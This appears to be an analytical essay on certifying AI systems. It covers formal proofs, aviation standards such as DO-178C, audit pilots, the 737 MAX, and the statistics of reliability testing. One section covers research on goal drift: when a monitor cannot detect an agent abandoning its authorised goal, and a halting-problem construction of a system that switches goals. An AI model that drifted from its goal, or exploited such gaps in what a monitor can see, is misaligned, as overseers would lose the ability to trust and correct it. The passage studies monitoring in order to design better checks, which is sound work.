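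To see how such a certificate could work, suppose an electricity grid's frequency must stay within 0.5 hertz of its target. The world model implies that a neural controller reduces any deviation to at most 80% of its size at each step, while disturbances add at most 0.05 hertz. If the deviation is at most 0.5 hertz now, it is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.45 hertz at the next step. The same calculation applies at every later step, so this short argument shows that the frequency never leaves the permitted band, which no finite series of tests could show.

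The example also shows why the approach might scale. Finding a suitable argument for a real grid could be very hard, but checking one is much easier. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposes leaving the search to AI systems and keeping the checking program small and trusted. The authority wouldn't need to trust the AI that found the argument, since a faulty argument would fail the check. This is the best reason to think that proof could work for systems too complex for people to inspect.

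The framework's main test so far is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA (2025) planned a "gatekeeper" that would combine a formal world model and safety specifications with machine-learning components to identify and reduce the risks posed by other AI agents. The first applications were to be computer-controlled physical systems.

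ARIA has since changed the programme. In November 2025, it announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had cancelled the selection of a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the workflow. Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to mathematical tools instead. According to its 2026 programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped the next funding round for physical applications and moved its demonstrations towards cybersecurity. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

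These reasons concern the speed of AI development and the prospects for agreement, and do not show that the mathematics failed. But the cancelled round would have provided some of the most relevant evidence on whether world models of physical systems can be good enough. Software is easier to model because engineers can know its rules exactly. Modelling a physical system can take much more work. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 professionals to model pharmaceutical supply chains.

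Ammann adds that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about evaluating models that have surpassed human experts, noting that formal verification still requires somebody to check that its inputs are well specified. In the grid example, the arithmetic is quick, but someone who knows the grid has to judge whether 0.05 hertz is the largest disturbance to plan for. If the sudden loss of a power station adds 0.3 hertz, the deviation could reach 0.7 hertz even though the proof is valid.

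### Making the last steps explicit

In *Certifiable AI*, Landgrebe (2022) argues that nobody can give a causal explanation of a network with millions or billions of interacting parameters, and that the methods sold as explanations give users only a subjective impression of how the network works. He proposes building certifiable systems from separate components, as engineers build aircraft. Some components could be neural networks, provided that the system's last steps consist of explicit logic.

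His example is a chatbot that handles customers' requests to an electricity company. Earlier components, possibly including networks, translate each sentence into a logical formula. A theorem prover then checks whether the formula amounts to a known request, such as revoking a contract. Its rules list synonyms, so "annulment" and "withdrawal" both count as revocation. Finally, a rules engine carries out the request, or passes the sentence to a person if no formula fits. The certificate would rest on a clear specification and systematic testing, without a formal proof about the whole system.

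Explicit final steps limit what the program can do to a list that an assessor can read, and they let it hand over cases it cannot process. Landgrebe also claims that they make the whole system reliable, but only if the translations into logic are correct. If a network translates "I would never revoke my contract" as a request for revocation, the theorem prover will reason correctly from the wrong formula and the company will cancel the contract. Determinism doesn't prevent this, because a network with fixed settings can return the same wrong answer every time.

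His argument also overstates how much certification depends on causal understanding. A verifier needs only a network's equations, so it can prove a property of a network that nobody can explain. Explanations can miss violations that a proof finds. Kumar applied SHAP, a popular method for scoring how much each input contributed to a prediction, to sites where a model broke one of the rules. The input responsible for the violation could rank last of the four. Landgrebe himself accepts that engineers certify aircraft without an exact model of lift, by specifying and testing them under stated conditions. He also allows that some purely statistical systems could be certifiable, for instance in factory quality control, where simple physical laws dominate.

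Another route is to replace the network with code that can be proved correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the procedure as Python code, and a verification tool proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He calls it a toy example. The proof applies to the extracted code, so the manufacturer would have to deploy that code in place of the network. This is clearly an improvement for addition, but there may be no short program to extract from a network that recognises runways.

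### Whether a proof can cover a physical machine

Computer scientists argued about the value of such proofs long before neural networks became important. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose errors. Proofs about programs don't get this scrutiny because they are long and dull, and hardly anybody reads them. The three also argued that people's requirements are informal while a program is formal, so the step between the two must be informal as well.

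The first argument is now much weaker. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, and many people have examined and used the small program at its core. Readers can therefore scrutinise the checker instead of each proof. The point about informal requirements still stands, because the statement given to the checker may not accurately express what people wanted.

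Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, objected instead that a proof can be conclusive about a program running on an abstract machine, whose behaviour follows from definitions, but not about one running on a physical computer. Chips overheat and memory decays, so only observation can establish that a particular computer behaves like the abstract machine. Defenders of verification protested that they had never claimed otherwise. If so, both sides agreed that a proof shows only that the system will have the stated property if the hardware and surroundings behave as the model assumes.

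Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, applies this objection to AI. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered errors in the program, but not the atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Roughly half of such missions have failed, so on these figures perfect software would lower the failure rate to about 40%.

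He doubts that researchers can build adequate models for the threats that matter most. He argues that deciding whether an arbitrary DNA sequence could harm people would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. The starting data are also lacking. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also describes the necessary biology as far beyond the state of the art.

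These figures are a persuasive argument against being able to prove that a DNA synthesiser can never do harm, but they matter much less for a proof that it will refuse a listed set of sequences. As one reader commented under Dickson's essay, the proposals he criticised were for this narrower kind of guarantee. A certifier could verify, without simulating any bodies, that the machine compares each order with the list and stops if there is a match. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and a dangerous sequence that nobody has recognised would pass the check.

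Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with Tegmark in 2023, accepted most of Dickson's points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't need to verify arbitrary existing ones. They also don't have to simulate everything from the level of atoms, because each branch of engineering has models of its components that are supported by experiments and more fundamental physics. A chip designer can reason about zeros and ones because the rules for laying out circuits make the hardware behave digitally.

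Omohundro's example of a failure shows how much a proof depends on those layers. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents. A correct proof that assumed memory keeps its contents would still have left the system open to attack. Omohundro proposes modelling the electrical effect as well and proving that no program can trigger it. That closes the known weakness, but engineers learned that they needed the more detailed model only after somebody had found the effect.

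Dickson also asks how users can know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. A buyer can't easily rule out a hidden circuit or a manufacturing defect, and the user of an online chatbot can't see which model is answering. Ammann treats this as an open problem for the ARIA programme. Cryptographic signatures can tie a certificate to a particular file, and inspectors can examine factories and data centres. To check software that a firm runs on its own computers, the authority would need access that the firm may not want to give.

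Dickson conceded that AI would help find proofs but saw little evidence that it would help with models and specifications. Language models have since drafted specifications in the AutoAssumption experiment, but for mathematical problems, which are far easier to state precisely than harm to a human body or the effects of misleading news.

Fetzer's and Dickson's arguments count against certainty, and only indirectly against formalisation. Instead of requiring proof that a chip works, a rulebook can require that 1,000 chips run for a stated time at a stated temperature with no more than a stated number of failures. An assessor can apply that rule without interpretation. The verdict would sometimes be wrong, as any verdict based on observation can be. People would have to choose the test and the limits, but they might do this once for a whole class of machines.

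### What the undecidability results rule out

A more ambitious argument is that mathematics shows rules to be insufficient. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two precise results about goal drift, which happens when an AI system stops pursuing the goal its users set. Both results would apply to a certifier who had to rule out goal drift, but neither is about certification in general.

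The first result shows that a monitor cannot always tell from an agent's internal record alone whether the agent stuck to its goal, because the record may lack the necessary information. Suppose a coding agent has to update service A, which it can reach only through an alias, a name that stands for some server. In one run the alias leads to service A, and in another it leads to service B. The agent receives the same replies and takes the same steps in both runs, so the two internal records are identical. A monitor that gives one verdict for each record must therefore give both runs the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

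The proof doesn't limit the monitor's intelligence or require that a computer could carry out its reasoning, so a human expert with the same record could also only guess. Resolving the problem takes more information, such as an authenticated identity for the server, which software can check. Li and colleagues say that tests can be automated once the identity is available. Their result is a reason to specify what evidence an applicant must supply, and a rulebook can do so.

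The second result concerns the future and uses Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. For any program P and any input to it, we can build an AI system as follows.

1. The system starts out pursuing the authorised goal.
2. At each step, it also carries out one instruction of P on the chosen input.
3. If P halts, the system switches permanently to a different goal.

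This system keeps its authorised goal for ever if and only if P never halts. Suppose a certifying algorithm always finished and correctly determined whether a system will keep its goal. Running it on the system built from P would then determine whether P halts. No algorithm can do that for every P, so no such certifying algorithm exists. Combining several algorithms produces another algorithm, so the same proof applies.

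The proof assumes that the certifier must handle every system of this kind. An authority could instead accept only systems in a form that a verifier can always analyse, such as Kumar's trees, or controllers with an argument like the one for the electricity grid. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory and running time. For any fixed number of steps, a certifier could in principle simulate the system and see whether the goal changes, although the simulation might take too long to be useful.

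An authority can also let the procedure return "undetermined" instead of "certify" or "refuse". The theorem doesn't rule out a procedure that is right whenever it returns one of the other two answers. If the rulebook treats "undetermined" as a refusal, every case has a verdict, but the authority will turn away some systems that would have kept their goals. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many useful systems verifiers can analyse, which the theorem doesn't address.

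Li and colleagues themselves suggest checking during operation. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then a run of L units is entirely correct with probability at least p^L. With p = 0.95, this lower bound is about 51% for 13 units and 49% for 14. A designer who requires at least an even chance of a flawless run would therefore schedule a check every 13 units. A machine can follow this schedule once p has been measured for the actual task and somebody has decided that an even chance is good enough.

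The theorem doesn't show that human judgement can fill the gap algorithms leave. Li and colleagues encourage the idea that it can by recalling Turing's distinction between ingenuity, which is needed to follow rules, and intuition, which is needed to recognise when an extension of the rules is valid. But answering every such question correctly would require an ability that no algorithm has, and they acknowledge that a claim to find this in humans "requires a separate argument".

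Ordinary experience gives little support for such a claim. Let P be a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. P runs for ever exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, is true. A system that switches goals if P halts will therefore keep its goal for ever only if the conjecture is true. A panel of experts asked to certify this system could not justify an answer either way about whether it will keep its goal. They could refuse to certify it or ask the manufacturer to remove the switch, but a rulebook could require either.

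The paper's conclusion that human judgement is "ineliminable" has a different basis. Li and colleagues apply it only to systems that serve human purposes, and hold that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and change these systems' goals. The halting problem can neither support nor undermine this claim about who is entitled to decide. The claim is also compatible with a good deal of formalisation. A legislature could exercise its authority when it adopts the rulebook, and neither theorem gives a reason why it must do so again for each system.

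## Certification by checklist and prescriptive standard

Civil aviation has certified software with something close to a rulebook since 1982, when the first version of the standard now called DO-178C appeared. The current version dates from 2011 and is the usual route to approval for software on commercial aircraft. The FAA accepts conformity with it as a way to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. Manufacturers may use other methods if the certifiers agree, so there is some room for negotiation.

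### Objectives, levels and coverage

DO-178C divides software into five levels according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. At level A a failure could be catastrophic, and at level E it would not affect safety. The standard sets 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E.

Most objectives describe an activity or a property of a document. For example, developers must check that the software requirements satisfy the functional, performance and safety requirements of the larger system. They must also control every version of the code, the requirements and the test results, so that nobody tests one version and installs another.

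The objectives for testing come closest to rules that need no interpretation. Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code these tests run. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the product. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false.

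Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest of these measures. Suppose the landing aid shows guidance only if the camera has found the runway (A) and at least one of two altitude sensors is working (B or C):

show guidance if A and (B or C)

Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, produce both outcomes for the decision and for every condition. But if a programmer had typed "A or (B or C)" by mistake, the program would still pass both tests. MC/DC therefore also requires evidence that each condition can change the decision by itself, which four tests can provide here.

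| Test | Runway found (A) | Sensor B works | Sensor C works | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | shown |
| 2 | no | yes | no | not shown |
| 3 | yes | no | no | not shown |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | shown |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair. Test 2 exposes the mistake, because the faulty program would show guidance without a runway. Software can calculate this coverage, and two assessors with the same program and tests will get the same answer.

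### The argument that the standard leaves unstated

An aircraft can be unsafe even if its software meets every objective in DO-178C. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that none of these objectives directly measures how the software affects the safety of the aircraft, or even whether the software is correct. The objectives concern indirect evidence that an assessor can check, such as whether somebody reviewed the requirements. The safety analysis falls outside the standard, so the software team has to take its safety requirements as given.

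The text also does not directly explain why meeting the objectives should give confidence in safety. Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, set out to supply the missing argument, and Holloway and Graydon (2018) published the full reconstruction under the same title. The argument's main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Narrower conclusions support it, such as that the software requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements and that versions are adequately controlled. These rest ultimately on plain facts, such as that the developers have identified the items they need to control.

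Holloway and Graydon found it difficult to discern this argument's warrants, the reasons why its evidence supports its conclusions. An assessor can confirm that a list of controlled items exists without knowing what it contributes to safety, which makes the check quick and consistent. But when technology changes, assessors can't tell from the list of objectives alone which ones still serve their purpose. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a ban on most backward jumps in a program, which may have prevented faults in assembly language but makes no sense for most modern programming languages.

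Graydon and Holloway are unconvinced by the usual defence of the standard, that aviation software has an excellent safety record. Careful developers might produce safe software with or without the standard, and nobody has measured how closely conformity correlates with safety. Stories about lenient assessors also suggest that people apply the standard differently. They call relying on such a standard an unplanned experiment, in which developers build the software first and find out later whether it is safe.

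That argument concerns missing evidence and doesn't show that DO-178C fails. The standard might help by keeping incompetent developers out of the industry, or by giving certifiers the power to demand a better design. The objectives could then be quite ambiguous and still improve safety, if the assessors can recognise an unsafe system. But the improvement would then depend largely on the assessors' judgement.

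### What loses its meaning for a trained network

DO-178C fits software that engineers build by refining requirements step by step into code. They can trace each part of the program back to a requirement and write a test for it. Goodloe argues in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that this method breaks down when the only specification is a large set of examples. This is usually the case for components that recognise objects in images.

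An assessor then learns very little from structural coverage. The small network from the discussion of formal proofs computes y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), and y must not exceed 0.3 when both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose faulty training doubled the second term. Two tests, one with inputs 0.51 and 0.50 and the other with 0.50 and 0.51, would switch each ReLU unit both on and off. Their outputs, 0.01 and 0.02, are well below the limit. But with inputs 0.4 and 0.6 the network returns 0.4, which is above the limit. The tests covered both states of every unit but missed the fault because it was in a number, not in a branch of the program.

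Testing also requires an oracle, a way to determine the correct output. People can label every photograph in a test set, but the labels don't define the correct output for other photographs. Goodloe concludes that engineers can at best make a statistical argument about those.

Version control still makes sense for a neural network, but must now include the training data. System-level requirements also remain useful where engineers can state them. Goodloe recommends concentrating on applications that people already know how to specify, such as fuel management or aircraft collision avoidance. This would preserve much of the existing approach, but mostly by excluding tasks such as runway recognition, for which machine learning is most attractive.

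### Three properties without criteria

The Overarching Properties (Intent, Correctness and Innocuity) came from an attempt to state what existing standards were meant to achieve. Their history is close to a natural experiment on formalisation, because the group behind them first tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has them.

As Daw and Holloway recount, the FAA invited experts from industry and government to reduce the objectives in existing standards to a small set. The experts presented three properties at a public workshop in September 2016, where reactions ranged from deep scepticism to wild enthusiasm. They spent most of 2017 and 2018 on criteria, which they intended to publish with the properties. Case studies completed in 2018 exposed deficiencies in approaches that relied on criteria, and in 2019 the group published the properties alone.

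These people knew the field and wanted criteria, so their failure to produce them is better evidence than a philosopher's doubts. But they were one group working for about two years, and the criteria had to suit every kind of product and every development method. Criteria for a single class of product may be much easier to write. Wasson and Holloway make clear in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (2022) that the Overarching Properties do not replace standards such as DO-178C.

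The published framework still requires applicants to define criteria for evaluating their evidence and to show that the evidence meets them. Applicants therefore set the criteria for each project instead of taking them from a general standard, and the authority has to decide whether those criteria are good enough. Wasson and Holloway propose that applicants set out their reasons as structured arguments, which give both sides a basis for negotiating an agreement.

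One of several trials on machine-learning components listed by Daw and Holloway concerned a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in the backup power supply of an aircraft's recorder. The assessors could establish Innocuity, but they could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because the data might not have been representative. An authority could therefore accept that any parts of the monitor that aren't required do no unacceptable harm, but not that anyone should rely on its readings.

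A trial on another detection network showed that it was hard to specify the operating conditions and to decide how much verification was enough. Arguments for a landing-guidance system centred on the quality of its training data, its measured performance and its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. Engineers had an easier start with a collision-avoidance network because it imitated a table of advice that others had already validated. They could combine formal verification with in-flight safeguards. The properties helped to locate the gaps in each case, but whether a gap was tolerable still had to be decided for the particular product.

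### A bank and an art installation

The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) covers two pilots in which assessors applied AI checklists at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta. The accounting firm Ernst & Young used a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to examine how the bank manages AI. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, applied its own certification scheme to a system that suggests what staff should discuss next with a customer.

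The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* reports that, in the second assessment, the Institute first calibrated its scheme to the system by mapping the field, identifying possible effects and consulting experts. The bank then answered the questions and supplied documents, which the Institute scored. According to ION Analytics' *First independent certification of responsible AI launches*, assessors give each answer 0 to 5 points and combine these into a score for each broad topic. The system received a provisional certificate.

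The Institute removed or changed only about five of roughly 100 questions, which suggests that most of a general questionnaire can be used on a real system. But some requirements did not apply to the recommender, and the assessors adjusted the required scores because they considered it low-risk. Experts had therefore decided which requirements mattered and how many points were enough before the score was calculated.

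The assessment of the bank's management ran into more trouble. The participants debated what words such as "organization" and "bias" meant and how the meaning affected conformity. The bank could not always tell whether it needed every item of evidence on a list. Both the bank and Ernst & Young found it hardest to establish whether the bank had found all its AI models, since some were inside purchased software or in departments that nobody associated with AI.

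The bank's risk-mitigation score on a separate Canadian government questionnaire rose during the pilot. This is encouraging, but without a comparison bank nobody can separate the effect of the draft standard from that of close attention and expert help. The certificate for the recommender is also weak evidence of independent scrutiny, because the bank was a member of the Institute and had built its responsible-AI practice with the Institute's support. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) uses the pilot as a case study and proposes third-party certification until regulation catches up.

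In the other pilot, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025, *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*) first tried and failed to certify the emotion-recognition component of RIOT, an interactive film whose plot depends on the viewer's facial expression. They used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire covering six topics. The original developers had left the project, so the researchers had to assume which network the installation used and treat articles and videos as its documentation.

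*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* examines reliability and fairness. Reliability seemed certifiable once the tests and documents were improved, but fairness did not, because the available material defined neither a measure of fairness nor the groups to compare. The paper credits the questionnaire's detail with making oversights less likely, but criticises its near-duplicate questions and the lack of guidance on how to answer them.

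For the follow-up, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) built a copy of the network and then improved it. The copy chose correctly among four emotions about 54% of the time, but it gave its chosen answer a probability of only about 27%, barely above the 25% each answer would get if all four were equally likely. A form that recorded only accuracy would have missed this. However, the copy had about 1,700 adjustable parameters and the original had 15,640, so the original may not have had the same weakness.

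The improved network reached 68.19% accuracy, above the required 60%, and its average confidence rose to 78.7%. Autischer and colleagues count the higher confidence as an improvement in reliability. But if the figure covers all the test images, the network's average confidence now exceeds its accuracy by about ten percentage points. A checklist item that rewards high confidence would encourage this overconfidence. A better item would require confidence to match accuracy, which a machine could check just as easily.

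Accuracy for people aged 70 or over was 45.61%, compared with more than 68% for everyone younger. The assessors accepted this because they had found no further training data and elderly people were not the installation's main audience. They say the shortfall would have to be resolved before certification for other uses. They also accepted a gap of 7.85 percentage points between racial groups. The network passed on the two topics they examined, but they did not examine two others that they had rated at the same medium risk. The same people built the network, chose what to examine and decided that it passed. They acknowledge that a third party would provide additional validation, and that passing does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act.

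### Does every rule need another rule?

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) offers a general explanation for why such decisions keep arising. Kant argued that no rule can tell people how to apply rules, because they would also need to know how to apply that rule. He concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instructions. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them in a particular case.

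Such a regress can easily start in certification. Suppose a standard requires adequate testing for the landing aid. Under a second rule, testing is adequate if the images are representative, and under a third, they are representative if they include all permitted weather. Somebody still has to decide whether thin haze counts as clear daylight.

Ludwig Wittgenstein sharpened the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 and continues correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is going on in the same way. Any explanation the teacher gives can also be misread, so it seems that no rule ever determines what to do next.

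But Wittgenstein did not accept that conclusion. He thought there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what trained people do as a matter of course. If the regress proved that applying a rule takes expert judgement, it would prove this for adding 2 as well as for approving aircraft, and adding 2 plainly doesn't take expert judgement. A computer running a program that measures MC/DC also carries out its instructions without a further rule for how to apply them.

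Kant's "judgement" includes every application of a general idea to a particular thing, even recognising a cat as a cat. The contextual judgement that matters for certification is much narrower and begins only where the rules leave a case open. The regress argument shows that rules are useless to somebody who cannot apply them at all, but not that competent assessors will disagree or have anything to decide.

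H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) offers a more useful test. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car is a doubtful case. He called this feature of general terms their open texture. It arises because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't settled what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Hart also insisted that most cases are clear, because otherwise rules couldn't guide anyone.

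The certification items in this section can be sorted in the same way.

| Item | What a rule can settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The tests achieve MC/DC | The whole item, given the program and tests | Nothing |
| Accuracy is at least 60% | Whether the measured figure passes | Whose faces to test, and why 60% is enough |
| Gaps between groups are acceptable | The size of each gap | How large a gap this use can tolerate |
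| The inventory of AI models is complete | Whether each listed model has a record | Which models nobody has found |
| The software requirements satisfy the system's safety requirements | Whether each has a link to the other | Whether the linked requirement is sufficient |
| The data represent conditions in service | Whether listed conditions occur in the data | Which unlisted conditions matter |

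A regulator could settle one of the open questions by choosing a maximum gap between groups, and later assessors would only have to measure the gap. An incomplete inventory is mainly a lack of information, and good judgement doesn't help an assessor who doesn't know that a model exists. Whether the data are representative looks hardest to settle in advance, because they may differ from the world in a relevant way that nobody has thought of.

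Answers to hard cases can also accumulate. A companion document to DO-178C contains 84 frequently asked questions and 21 discussion papers, which respond to concerns from industry and regulators over the years. Regulators can make many hard cases easy this way while the technology remains similar, but they have had less time to do it with AI. The Standards Council of Canada notes that an organisation may manage older kinds of AI well and still be immature in its handling of generative AI. This left the pilot's participants unsure how such an organisation could conform to every part of the standard.

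### What a checklist is good for

A checklist can be useful even if it doesn't guarantee safety. Two manufacturers with level B software face the same objectives, and an assessor who dislikes one of them can't add objectives for it. Both can read the objectives before they start designing, when changes are easier to make. If the authority refuses approval, it can name the unmet objective, and the manufacturer can correct the fault or dispute the finding. A court has less to review when a certifier reports only that the product did not seem safe.

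Explicit checklist items also leave a record. Readers of the second study of the art installation can see that the network recognised the emotions of people over 70 less than half the time, and can object to the decision to accept this. An expert's unexplained approval would have hidden both. Even for steps that require judgement, it is therefore useful that others can audit a checklist.

The argument from cost is weaker. A settled list saves both sides from arguing about the objectives for every product, but Graydon and Holloway report that expense is one of the main complaints about safety standards. The bank's staff also found it laborious to understand the requirements and gather support across departments. Nor does a list guarantee equal treatment, since two assessors can interpret an item such as "bias" differently. These problems are reasons to write better items, but they don't show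 that assessors would be cheaper or more consistent without a list.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The strongest recent evidence against relying on compliance comes from aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false reading, which caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The software behaved as specified, so testing more of the code would not have prevented the crashes.

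The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. In its 2019 report, the panel found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted. Separate groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. The FAA knew too little about the system, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel warned that regulations cannot address every scenario, so complying with all of them does not necessarily ensure safety.

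Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement and counteract it. Such an assumption affects how severe a failure is judged to be, which determines how much rigour the standards require. An error at that point therefore carries into the later checks, even if an assessor performs each of them correctly. Holloway and Graydon identified this weakness when they found that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements.

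Still, the accidents are poor evidence for replacing rules with discretion. The assumption about pilots was itself an expert judgement. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the panel found signs that some had faced undue pressure. It also found that the fragmented documents made it hard to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance. A simple rule against letting a single sensor trigger such a function would have blocked the design, whatever anyone believed about pilots' reactions.

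The FAA later required a redesign in which MCAS compares the readings from two sensors, a requirement that regulators can easily add to a checklist. The panel also recommended that certifiers evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including its effects on the crew. A rule can require certifiers to hold such a review and record who took part, but they still have to work out which of the many possible interactions between the change, the aircraft and its pilots could be dangerous.

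## What test suites can and cannot show

Most of DO-178C's objectives concern how developers built the software, whereas testing measures what the finished system does. Testing works as well on a neural network whose inner workings nobody can explain. It also seems easy to turn into a rule: certify the system if it fails few enough tests. Statisticians can calculate how many tests this rule requires, provided that the tests resemble the system's later use.

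### How many tests without a failure

Suppose the landing aid gives wrong guidance on a fraction p of approaches. Each test is one approach, and the tests are independent of one another. The probability that the aid passes n tests in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the authority needs a run of passes so long that an aid with failure rate p would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

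(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000, ln(0.05) is about −2.9957 and ln(0.9999) is about −0.000100005. Dividing the first by the second gives 29,956 tests. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the number of tests is roughly 3/p.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 approaches | 299 approaches |
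| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 approaches | 2,995 approaches |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 approaches | 29,956 approaches |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a million hours | about 3 million hours |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours |

The 95% is a property of the procedure. If an authority tested many aids with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, it would pass about 5% of them and reject the other 95%. The 95% is not the probability that a particular aid is good enough, which also depends on how reliable such aids usually are.

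The rule can reject good systems. An aid that fails once in 100,000 approaches is ten times better than required, yet it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 tests. If the rule allows one failure, the authority needs about 47,400 tests for the same confidence, but it would reject this aid only about 8% of the time. The authority has to choose between the two rules before testing starts. If it extends the test only after seeing a failure, it gives the aid a second chance to pass and can no longer claim 95% confidence.

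Authorities often want far more reliability than this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement excluded software faults, which they consider unreasonable wherever engineers quantify other risks. But the 3 billion hours of testing needed to show such a rate would take about 342,000 years, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

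Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long engineers would have to test a system to see its first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is 1,141,550 years if they test one copy and 114 years if they test 10,000 copies at once.

Cars present the same problem at a lower level of reliability. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, and the manufacturer would probably have changed the software long before then. Cars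 in service can cover that distance much faster, but they would have to be allowed on the road before this evidence existed.

One shortcut engineers have tried is to keep fixing faults and predict the final version's reliability from how failures become rarer. When Littlewood and Strigini applied this method to a command-and-control system, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Frequent faults show up early, so each later repair improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

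Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, that is about one failure in 93 million hours. But separate teams can misunderstand the same requirement, and neural networks trained on the same photographs could easily share errors. Without the assumption of independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%. Testing can't justify the assumption, because engineers would have to measure joint failures as rare as the system failures they couldn't measure.

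*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

Many uses of AI need much less reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A manufacturer can run 2,995 tests. Regulators can use the arithmetic to write rules about which claims testing can support, so it doesn't count against formalised certification in general. Any authority that accepts a stronger claim must be relying on other evidence.

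### Where the tests come from

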